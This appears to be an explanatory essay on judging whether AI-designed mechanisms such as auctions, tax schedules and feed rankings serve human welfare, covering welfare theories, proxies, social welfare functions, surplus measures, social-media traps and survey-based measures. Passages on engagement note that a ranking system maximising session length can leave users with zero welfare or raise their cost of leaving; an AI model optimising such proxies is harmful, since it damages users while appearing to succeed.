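# Checking whether AI-designed mechanisms serve human welfare

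## What a learned mechanism is, and what serving welfare would mean

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people do or report into an outcome, such as who gets what and who pays. Examples include auctions, income taxes, the matching of pupils to schools and the ranking of posts in a news feed. For most of the twentieth century, economists derived these rules by hand, choosing the properties they wanted and proving which rules had them. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed that a computer search for a mechanism tailored to the problem, according to the history in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), and from about 2017 researchers trained neural networks to do the searching.

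A learned mechanism is a set of rules that a machine-learning system found by maximising a stated objective, such as revenue, total income, equality or votes. Rules can score highly on that objective without making people's lives better.

### From a sealed bid to two training loops

Suppose two people want the same bicycle. One would pay up to 100 pounds for it and the other up to 70, but the seller knows neither figure. Each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bid wins. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains that the payment rule affects how honestly people bid. If the winner pays a price fixed in advance, anyone who wants the bicycle at that price has reason to exaggerate. If the winner pays her own bid, both have reason to bid low, because a buyer who pays the full amount the bicycle is worth to her gains nothing by winning.

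If the winner instead pays the losing bid, the keener buyer can bid her true value of 100 and win the bicycle for 70, a gain of 30. Lowering her bid to 80 would leave the price at 70, and lowering it to 60 would lose her the bicycle. Bidding truthfully is the best choice whatever the other person bids, and economists call a mechanism with this property strategyproof. Regret is the most a participant could gain by misreporting instead of telling the truth, and it measures how far a mechanism is from being strategyproof. The keener buyer's regret is zero when winners pay the losing bid, but close to 30 when winners pay their own bids and the rival bids 70, because she could have won with a bid of 71.

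*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI-based policy-making, defines a mechanism as a set of actions open to each participant and an outcome rule, which assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. In the auction, the actions are the possible bids, and the outcome rule fixes the winner and the price. The planner, the person, institution or AI system that sets the rules, looks for the mechanism that does best on some objective once each participant has settled on their best reply to the others. Having to account for these replies makes the problem hard. Theorists worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item more than forty years ago, but Tacchetti and colleagues report that the case of two bidders and a bundle of two items is still only partly solved.

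Machine learning replaces the derivation with two nested training loops. In the inner loop, the rules stay fixed while simulated participants try different behaviour and keep what increases their own reward. In the outer loop, the planner changes the rules in the direction that should raise the score produced by this behaviour, and the inner loop runs again with the new rules. The planner is looking for the rules φ that maximise W(φ, π(φ)), where W is the score and π(φ) is how participants behave once they have adapted to φ.

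In a learned auction, a neural network takes bids as input and outputs an allocation and payments. Its designers can build some requirements into the network's structure, such as nonnegative payments. They usually encourage strategyproofness by penalizing regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the resulting procedure, in which an inner loop searches for each bidder's most profitable lie and an outer loop adjusts the network to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable.

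Other designs put learners in the inner loop. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used simulated workers, who learned by trial and error to maximise their after-tax income minus the effort of earning it, while a simulated planner learned to set tax rates. If planner and workers learn equally fast, the rules always lag behind the workers' behaviour, and training may not settle. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise for 50 million steps without taxes. Another billion steps followed with taxes, which were highly random at first so that the workers would meet many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise in earnest. In a well-known redistribution game, the inner loop used behavioural clones, which are models trained to imitate human players. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI system acting as the researcher runs the outer loop.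 It changes the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to another AI system, which writes the players' strategies, and it judges the result against a welfare objective.

Real people seldom take part in the training because collecting their responses is slow and expensive. Instead, the inner loop uses a model to simulate their behaviour, and the outer loop uses a number as a proxy for their welfare.

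### What the number would have to stand for

Welfare is how well people's lives go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the phrase "good for" to separate welfare from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, for example, but it is not good for the painting. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three kinds. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theories name goods, such as friendship, knowledge or health, that improve a person's life whether or not she wants them. Dolan and Metcalfe find the same division in public policy. Much of social policy has worked from lists and economists have worked from preferences, while official interest in mental states is more recent.

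Each account calls for different data. A researcher who equates welfare with satisfied preferences looks at what people choose, buy, refuse or vote for. *Measuring well‐being for public policy* (Dolan and Peasgood, 2008) uses income to represent this family of measures. A hedonist would want reports of feelings, taken as close as possible to the moment. Someone who defines welfare as a list of goods would collect school results, years of healthy life and facts about friendships. Life satisfaction doesn't fit neatly into any of these accounts. *The measurement of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2019) separates experience, a person's emotional state at a given time, from evaluation, a considered judgement about life or some part of it. Life satisfaction is an evaluation, so a person can judge her life a success even if she feels wretched on most days.

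A single mechanism can serve someone well on one account and badly on another. Suppose a woman spends two hours every evening on a video app, which she freely chooses over everything else on her phone. Judged by her choices, the app's ranking system serves her well. If she feels flat and irritable while she scrolls, it serves her badly on the hedonist's measure. If she has stopped seeing her friends on those evenings, that is a loss on any list of goods that includes friendship, even if she does not miss them.

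Each account also faces a standard objection, which matters more when a learning system is maximising the measure. Philosophers challenge hedonism by describing a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to plug in, yet a planner rewarded only for felt experience would have to count it as a success if everyone did. Desire theories face the objection that people want some things out of ignorance or compulsion, and a system that selects what people see can shape the wants it then satisfies. List theories require someone to choose the items and weight them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would explain how to compare success in one's aims with, say, personal relations. Without such weights, a learning system has nothing definite to maximise.

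Dolan and Peasgood suggest judging any measure of welfare by whether it captures the right concept for public policy, whether it measures that concept well, and whether officials can use the result. When testing a mechanism, it seems wise to use measures from more than one account of welfare and check whether they move together. If they do, evaluators can judge the mechanism without first settling which account is right.

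### Proxies, and the case for making welfare explicit

Training requires a computable objective, which is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised or reported in place of welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a school with money to help some of its pupils pass a final exam. The school trains a model on past participants to predict which pupils the help will work for, and admits new pupils based on its predictions. The proxy is the model's accuracy. Better accuracy means more pupils pass, but it does not measure which pupils pass or how much passing is worth to them. Selected pupils may also decline, leaving places empty, and where places are scarce, pupils will compete to look suitable.

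Rosenfeld and Xu then show that accuracy is a formula for welfare, though an odd one. They write group welfare as the average over people of w × u, where u is what a person gets out of the policy and w is the weight the planner gives that person. Maximising accuracy is the same as maximising this average with equal weights, and with u set to 1 for people whose cases the model predicts correctly and 0 for everyone else. A planner who does this has taken a position, knowingly or not, on how to share out correct predictions. The planner could try to fix the formula by multiplying each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned. But people know that value and the planner does not, so they have reason to overstate it, as in the bicycle problem.

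An and Du argue that this holds for machine learning in general. In their view, the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, acts as a rule for combining people's interests. One of their examples is training language models on human comparisons between answers. Researchers have found that even when the designers meant to stay neutral, this training can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which options earn points for their place in each voter's ranking.

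Rosenfeld and Xu's remedy is to make social welfare a core criterion of the discipline, alongside optimisation, generalisation and expressivity. They want researchers to state which resource is scarce, who competes for it and what weights the objective uses, as routinely as they now discuss overfitting. In their view, fairness constraints are not enough, because they equalise benefits without promoting a larger total. For example, four people with 4 each are as equal as four people with 10 each. They concede that welfare economics requires comparing different people's utility and often assumes rational behaviour, and that there are alternatives such as Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people are able to achieve. The proposal is best read as a demand that planners state their weights explicitly, with the choice of weights left to them.

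### Four people, three divisions

A social welfare function is a formula that combines individuals' welfare into one score for the group. A small example shows how much the choice of function matters. A planner can choose one of three divisions among four people, and for simplicity the amounts measure welfare directly.

| Division | Amounts | Sum | Minimum | Product (fourth root) | Equality × productivity |
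|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 10 | 10.0 | 40 |
| B | 40, 9, 9, 9 | 67 | 9 | 13.1 | 36 |
| C | 4, 13, 13, 13 | 43 | 4 | 9.7 | 34 |

B has the largest sum, which is the utilitarian criterion. A has the highest minimum, the criterion for those who care most about the worst-off person. B also has the largest product, known as Nash welfare, which counts a gain relative to what the person already has, so doubling anyone's amount counts the same.

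The last column multiplies productivity by equality, a measure from Zheng and colleagues. They define productivity as the total and equality as 1 − G × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of people and G is the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and near 1 when one person has everything. In B it is 0.347, so equality is 0.537 and the score is 0.537 × 67, or 36, which is lower than A's.

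This score strongly favors equality, although it sounds like an even compromise. It equals the total minus a deduction, which is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people divided by n − 1. An extra unit for the richest person adds one to both the total and the deduction, so the score stays the same. B scores the same as four people with 9 each, because the top person's other 31 add nothing. With four people, the implied weights are 2 for the poorest, then 4/3, then 2/3, and 0 for the richest.

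Majority vote is another way to decide, and it gives a different answer, C. Three of the four people get 13 under C, compared with 10 under A and 9 under B, so C beats each alternative by three votes to one. But C comes last on the minimum, the product, and equality times productivity. A vote records which option each person prefers but not by how much, and the person left with 4 is outvoted. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the tyranny of the majority, in the redistribution study, whose planner was trained on majority votes.

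Even a single family of formulas can produce all three answers. Rosenfeld and Xu list one that subtracts λ times the variance from the average, where λ is how much the planner dislikes inequality. In the example, B wins if λ is below about 0.036, C wins if it is between about 0.036 and 0.049, and A wins if it is higher. Labels don't reliably identify the formula either. "Utilitarian" welfare in Rosenfeld and Xu's paper weights everyone equally, whereas the "utilitarian" objective of Zheng and colleagues gives more weight to people with lower incomes.

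Zhang and colleagues propose letting the participants vote on the objective before the planner starts. That would give the choice some legitimacy, but the options on the ballot would still limit the result. If the four people choose among the sum, the product and the minimum, three of them will vote for the minimum, because it leads to A, which gives each of them 10, while the sum and the product lead to B, which gives each of them 9. None of these formulas leads to C, the division those three people would have chosen directly.

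"This mechanism improves welfare" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the rule for measuring welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about learned taxes: how they rank against other taxes depends on the welfare function chosen. The choice matters less when a mechanism leaves everybody better off, because the sum, the minimum, the product and the vote then all agree. A study that reports results for each person, or at least each group, lets readers check whether this is the case.

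### Three questions for the evidence

Whether the score represents welfare depends on the chosen account of welfare, the quality of the proxy, and the rule for adding up welfare across people. If the score does not represent welfare, even a perfectly executed training run cannot correct the problem.

People may not behave as the test assumed. The planner learns about its rules only from the inner loop, so errors in the simulated participants become errors in the rules. Using clones of human players creates what Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox. Finding a good mechanism requires good models of people, but the data for those models come from people who were responding to a different mechanism. Models that assume self-interest instead of copying past play also have trouble, because behaviour away from equilibrium is rarely observed. People who know that their behaviour will train the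 mechanism may also change it to influence the result.

Whether a mechanism serves welfare also depends on whether its gains last and reach everyone affected. Simulations and laboratory games end after a set number of steps or rounds, while people go on adapting to a tax or a news feed for years. Training also counts only the participants it includes. Economists call an effect on people other than the one who chooses an externality. Externalities are common in allocation, where giving a place to one applicant closes it to another.

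### How far the field has come

In a perspective published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues judged that research on AI-designed mechanisms "remains largely at a proof-of-concept stage". They added that researchers themselves do not consider these mechanisms ready for real-world use, least of all in wealth redistribution or public health. Seven of the nine authors worked for Google DeepMind and another had co-written the tax study, so the caution comes from people with a stake in the method. The judgement is older than its publication date suggests, because the journal had accepted the article in July 2024.

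Later work has not overturned this conclusion for public policy. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tested a planner that decides where to put facilities on a map, but the residents were simulated agents following fixed rules, and the planner was scored on the number of visits they made. In May 2026 Rosenfeld and Xu wrote that most studies, with a few exceptions, still combine real data with simulated behaviour. An and Du list 18 open problems, including how to give learned mechanisms firm guarantees against manipulation and how to make fairness or market access hold reliably in use as well as in after-the-fact reports.

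Commercial platforms adopted learned mechanisms sooner. An and Du observe that many applied systems already learn their allocation and ranking rules from data. In the e-commerce advertising auctions they describe, designers keep a second-price template and tune its parameters to the platform's metrics. *EGA-V2* (2025), a framework for industrial advertising, trains its auction to maximise revenue while holding advertisers' measured regret at zero. That constraint protects advertisers from having to bid strategically, but it does not cover the people who see the advertisements.

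## Measuring welfare from choices and money

A majority vote ignores how strong people's preferences are. Economists measure the strength of a preference by what someone would give up to satisfy it, usually in money. This method suits the desire theory of welfare because it relies on people's choices.

### Consumer surplus

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for something, and willingness to accept is the smallest payment she would take to give it up. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she paid. The keener bidder's gain of 30 pounds on the bicycle was consumer surplus. Adding up everyone's surplus measures what a market or mechanism is worth to the people who use it.

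When a service is free, its whole value to the user is surplus. No price reveals that value, and researchers cannot sell people access to something they already have. *How much is social media worth* therefore used auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to stop using Facebook.

Willingness to accept is usually higher than willingness to pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) explain in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that the gap can be very large for free digital goods, because people who are not used to paying for them may say in protest that they would pay little. A mechanism can therefore look much better or worse depending on which measure an evaluator reports.

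### A procedure that makes honest answers pay

People who expect to receive whatever they ask for have a reason to exaggerate. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason by setting the price at random. For example, Nadia might need at least 40 pounds to give up a video app for four weeks.

1. Nadia names the smallest payment she would accept.
2. A computer draws an offer at random between 0 and 100 pounds.
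3. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the app and receives the offer. If it is lower, she keeps the app and receives nothing.

If she answers 40 and the computer draws 70, she receives 70 pounds for something worth 40 to her, a gain of 30. If she had said 60, she would have missed any offer between 40 and 60, and a draw of 50 would have gained her nothing instead of 10 pounds. If she had said 20, a draw of 30 would have obliged her to give up the app for 10 pounds less than it was worth to her. On average, she gains 18 pounds by answering honestly and 16 with either of these misstatements. As in the auction where the winner pays the losing bid, her answer determines whether she trades but not the price, so the procedure is strategyproof.

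But the reward for precision is small. An answer that is 5 pounds off costs Nadia about 12 pence on average, and even less if the researchers carry out only a few participants' choices. So the method depends on people understanding the rules and taking the question seriously.

### Putting a price on free digital goods

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mostly asked people whether they would keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The sum ranged from $1 to $1,000 across participants, and the researchers built a demand curve from the share of people who refused each amount. They promised to carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and to pay only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. Since no answer could change the sum on offer, nobody gained by lying. The more complex Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure produced values for Facebook that were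 not statistically different.

In representative samples of American Facebook users, the median person required $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap too much to show that the value fell. Students in a European laboratory valued a month of WhatsApp at a median of €536, Facebook at €97, digital maps at €59, Instagram at €6.79 and Twitter at nothing. In interviews, the students said they used WhatsApp to coordinate with almost everyone they knew.

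The researchers also collected 64,940 answers to hypothetical questions about losing a whole category of services for a year.

| Category | Median willingness to accept for one year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider changes between years more reliable than these levels, because people may answer differently when no money is at stake. The levels do look unreliable beside the Facebook result, since twelve months of Facebook at the 2017 price come to $453, more than people demanded to give up all social media for a year. Part of the gap probably arises because only Facebook users answered the monthly question, while a broader sample of internet users answered the yearly one.

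The larger problem for anyone testing a learned mechanism is that these figures are values for entire services. The $17,530 measures the loss from having no search engine, not the gain from a better ranking of results. An evaluator could ask people how much they would need to be paid to go back to the old ranking, but people could only answer sensibly if they had used both versions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the method measures value from the consumer's perspective. It can miss harm to other people and harm to users' health that the users do not fully appreciate.

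### When people use more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the user of an online platform as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the item on the screen and a long-run one that weighs up the whole session. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the chips in front of her. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping he will move it out of reach.

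The long-run self gets an average value v from each item while she is interested, and gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the chance that she is still interested is q. Once her interest ends she would like to leave, but with probability p an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits the platform at all, her expected welfare S and session length T are:

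S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants to see and the second covers those she sees because she cannot stop. More unwanted items lengthen the session and lower her welfare.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average, each with a net value of 1. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

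| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length (T) | Welfare (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Beyond the last row, visiting would leave her worse off than staying away, so she quits and her session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare.

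A platform could also reach 20 items per session with content that holds her interest longer. If q rises to 0.95 and p is zero, she wants all 20 items and her welfare is 20. The platform sees the same session length as in the last row of the table, where her welfare is zero. An experiment that compares two feeds by session length cannot distinguish these cases either.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but fails because it treats time spent as evidence of what they want. Removing the profit motive therefore would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also find that some moreishness can be best for the user when the content's value to the long-run self rises with its moreishness.

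The model shows how engagement and welfare can diverge, but it does not estimate how often they do. Its user foresees her own lapses, so her expected welfare never falls below zero. Someone who underestimates their lapses could do worse. If the model is roughly right, a decision to open an app is better evidence of welfare than the time spent in it, and a calm answer to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak question is better still. For example, the user in the last row of the table would give up the app without being paid.

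### When people use something because others do

Choices can mislead about welfare even when people have perfect self-control. A student may dislike an app and still demand a large payment to leave it, because leaving alone would cut her off from her friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on American college students in 2023. The *American Economic Review* published their study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in December 2025.

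The researchers asked users of TikTok or Instagram to value four weeks without the platform under three conditions. In the first, everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participating students at the same university to leave in return for payment. In the third, the accounts of all participating students would be deactivated at the same time. Students who did not use the platform answered only the question about the third condition.

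Bursztyn and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, but replaced the open question with a series of yes-or-no offers that narrowed each student's figure to a $20 range. For the collective question, they told students that one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and that the researchers would pay the others whatever they had required. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives the final figures. In the table, a positive number is the average payment students required, and a negative number is the average amount they would pay to make the deactivation happen.

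| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Others receive offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves, users' answers | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone leaves, non-users' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |

The usual measure of consumer surplus put TikTok's value at $55 a month for its average user in the sample. That measure compares using TikTok with being the only person who doesn't. The same average user was $24 worse off than if no participating student on campus had TikTok. The $79 difference between the $55 gain and the $24 loss is the cost of being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this result a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they wish did not exist.

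Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for a collective deactivation. Bursztyn and colleagues put the median Instagram user's value at plus $10, so more than half of the Instagram users in the sample were not in the trap. Among non-users, 83% would pay to remove TikTok and 56% to remove Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

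The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of switching things off. The value students placed on maps stayed large and positive when everyone would lose them. Students most often mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist.

The study's design calls for some caution. The collective deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never managed, so nobody experienced it. Students in the Instagram study had estimated a 45% chance, on average, of reaching that target. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. A simpler survey question also gave a different result for TikTok,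 with only 33% of its users saying they would prefer a world without it. The sign of the TikTok result is more convincing than its size, and the evidence on Instagram is weaker.

UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a model of how such traps may form. In the model, "instigators" join early because they gain visibility and status, and "resistors" follow once staying away hurts them too much socially.

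The trap matters for learned mechanisms because a platform usually tests a new feed on some users while everyone else stays on the platform. An algorithm trained to increase the payment each user would demand to leave could succeed by making it more painful to be absent. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies already have this incentive. To detect the harm, an evaluator has to ask people, including those who do not use the product, about a change that affects the whole group.

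### Which choices should count

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to keep measuring welfare from choices while accepting that choices can mislead. Roughly, it counts option A as better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. Where her choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options. Under weak assumptions, the rule never ranks options in a circle, and no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

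Suppose Nadia would accept as little as 10 pounds to give up her video app for a week when asked on a quiet morning, but would want at least 30 when asked in the middle of a video. Under the rule, giving up the app for more than 30 pounds makes her better off, because she would accept that on either occasion, and giving it up for less than 10 makes her worse off. The rule gives no answer for amounts in between, so the app's value to her is a range from 10 to 30 pounds.

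An evaluator can narrow the range by setting some choices aside, which Bernheim and Rangel allow as "principled refinements". The natural candidates are choices people made when they misunderstood the options or their consequences. If Nadia was too absorbed in the video to take in the question, the evaluator should exclude her evening answer and value the app at 10 pounds a week. But on a quiet morning she may have forgotten how much she relies on the app, in which case the evaluator should exclude her morning answer and value it at 30. A mechanism that pays her 20 pounds a week to give up the app makes her better off if its value to her is 10 pounds and worse off if it is 30.

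Someone therefore has to decide which choices were confused, since this can't be determined from the choices alone. Kleinberg and colleagues do this by treating the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. Bursztyn and colleagues make a milder decision of this kind when they exclude students who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with the valuation their own answers implied. Their results held when they included those students, and evaluators can run the same check whenever they exclude anyone's choices.

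In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the framework by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Inferring a person's underlying aims from her behaviour may need assumptions that nobody can verify, and he sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly. The defence is strongest when there is independent evidence of a mistake, such as a failed comprehension test. It is weaker for impulsive use, where a person may understand the options and still want different things at different times. A platform that decides for itself which of its users' choices were mistakes also has a conflict of interest.

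The framework does not remove the collective trap either. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there is not making a mistake, so her choice would still count after mistaken choices were set aside. The remedy is to offer her a different choice, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

### Whose pounds count for more

Willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has as well as on how much she wants something. The bidder who offered 100 pounds for the bicycle may be richer than the one who offered 70 and need it less. When an evaluator adds up surplus, each pound counts the same whoever gains or loses it, so a mechanism that maximises total surplus will tend to favour people with more to spend.

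Most economists accept that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Distributional weights account for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that falls as income rises. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents them as a way to make a dollar counted in the analysis represent the same amount of welfare at every income.

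A common formula sets the weight at (M/Y)^e, where Y is the person's income and M is the median income. The exponent e, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If e is 0, everyone's weight is 1. If e is 1, a pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income.

Suppose a new mechanism costs Asha 100 pounds a year and brings Ben 500. Asha earns 15,000 pounds, Ben earns 60,000, and the median income is 30,000 pounds.

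| Elasticity (e) | Asha's weight | Ben's weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +400 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | +50 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | −43 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −106 |

The mechanism passes easily without weights and fails once e exceeds about 1.16. Official estimates fall on both sides of that value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's manual for appraising public spending, cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. The Treasury uses the figure there to compare benefits now with benefits to a richer future population, but the same elasticity determines how to compare benefits to rich and poor people today.

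The United States briefly included such weights in its guidance on appraising regulations. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that the revision gave agencies the option of using weights based on the marginal utility of income. These weights counted effects on households below the median income more heavily and effects on households with higher incomes considerably less. The guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and the office withdrew it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

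Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, objected that weights would stop cost-benefit analysis from serving as a test of efficiency. In the example, the unweighted total of 400 pounds shows that Ben could compensate Asha in full and still be better off, which the weighted total does not show. The argument has force when a government can redistribute the gains through taxes and benefits. It is weaker when nobody pays the compensation, and the operator of a ranking system or an auction usually cannot arrange it.

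Weights can also produce odd results when applied to things other than income. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function* warns of large inefficiencies if agencies weight property losses, and of inequities in protection if they weight the value of reducing people's risk of death. An evaluator can avoid relying on a single contested number by publishing the unweighted gains and losses for each income group and the elasticity at which the verdict changes.

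## Measuring welfare by asking people

People's choices and payments can be misleading evidence of their welfare, so researchers also ask them how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that 89% of its members collect data on life satisfaction for their official statistics.

### Life satisfaction

The most common question asks people to judge their life as a whole. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of its current guidelines for statistics offices, uses the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD recommends this question for surveys with room for only one on well-being.

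The question takes seconds to answer, and it lets each person decide what matters in her life and how much, so the evaluator does not have to weigh friendship against income for her. It works best for lasting changes in someone's circumstances. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends it for changes such as unemployment or repeated flooding, and warns that it is unlikely to detect the effect of a single trip to the cinema. A better ranking of videos is probably more like the cinema trip, so the question may miss its effect too.

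Answers also depend on how and when people are asked. Asking about another subject first draws attention to that subject and can shift the answer, so both bodies recommend putting the question near the start of a survey, after the demographic questions. The Treasury also advises against comparing telephone answers with face-to-face ones. If an experimenter asks about life satisfaction just after a game has paid out, the answers may reflect the payout instead.

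The OECD's core module adds two questions. One asks how worthwhile people feel the things they do are, to capture their sense of purpose. The other asks about their average pain over the past seven days. All three questions together take about a minute.

### Feelings during the day

Experience sampling fits the hedonist's account of welfare better. Researchers prompt participants at random moments, usually on their phones, to rate how they feel at that moment. Mappiness, a British app, asks people how happy, relaxed and awake they are. HM Treasury reports that the app has gathered more than a million responses from tens of thousands of people since August 2010. Each response also records the person's activity and location, so an evaluator could compare how the same person feels while scrolling and while cooking dinner.

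A diary is less intrusive. People write down what they did during the day and rate each activity from −3, very unpleasant, to +3, very pleasant. Suppose Nadia, the user of the video app, spends two hours of a 16-hour day scrolling. She rates those hours −1 and the other 14 hours +1, so her average for the day is 0.75. If she spent the two hours with friends instead and rated them +2, her average would be 1.13. The OECD considers such diaries the gold standard for measuring experienced emotion in population surveys.

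Asking how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday is cheaper still. But yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, and only a large sample averages this out. The OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000, so most laboratory experiments are too small to use them.

Measures of feeling can miss what people find worthwhile. A father up at three in the morning with a sick child would rate the hour low but might still think it well spent. Frequent prompts to report feelings also interrupt people, and those who put up with them may not be typical.

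### Questionnaires with several items

A questionnaire can combine several answers on one theme, so that a mistaken or arbitrary answer to one question matters less. The WHO-5, a well-being index from the World Health Organization, asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a scale from 0 to 100. The PHQ-4 asks four questions about anxiety and depression and is scored from 0 to 12, with higher scores meaning more distress. The OECD recommends both for tracking mental health.

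Questionnaires such as the WHO-5 and PHQ-4 detect persistent trouble that a question about yesterday would miss. But their weights are fixed, so the WHO-5 counts waking up rested as much as having an interesting life, even for respondents who value one more than the other. The PHQ-4 also cannot show improvement in people who already score 0, so it would miss the benefit of a mechanism that made contented people happier.

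In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7010, a standard for AI systems. Musikanski and Havens (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI, and concede that building well-being into the life of an AI system is challenging. The standard gives engineers a list of indicators from scientifically validated indices, which IEEE contrasts with the usual practice of judging these systems by economic output. IEEE (2020) still lists the standard as active, and its stated purposes include identifying unintended users and unintended effects, which extends the inquiry beyond a product's customers. But IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, so a developer can follow it without having to show that anyone's life improved.

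### WELLBYs and pounds

An evaluator needs a common unit to compare a small gain for many people with a large gain for a few. One such unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Suppose a learned mechanism for allocating appointments raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 50,000 people, and the gain lasts two years. The total is 0.1 × 50,000 × 2, or 10,000 WELLBYs.

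HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

| Value of one WELLBY | Value of 10,000 WELLBYs |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | £100 million |
| £13,000 | £130 million |
| £16,000 | £160 million |

The mechanism passes at any of these values if it costs £90 million, but only near the top of the range if it costs £145 million.

The figures date from 2021 but remain current. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026) directs officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record, she referred to the 2021 edition and announced no revision.

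The two ends of the range come from different methods. For the lower end, the Treasury starts from the £70,158 it assigns to a year of life in full health. It assumes that people in full health score about 8 for life satisfaction and that a score of 1 is about as bad as being dead. A healthy year is then worth seven points, so each point is worth £70,158 divided by seven, or £10,023. There is little evidence for choosing 1. A small British survey found that the score was nearer 2, and using 2 would raise the result to £11,693.

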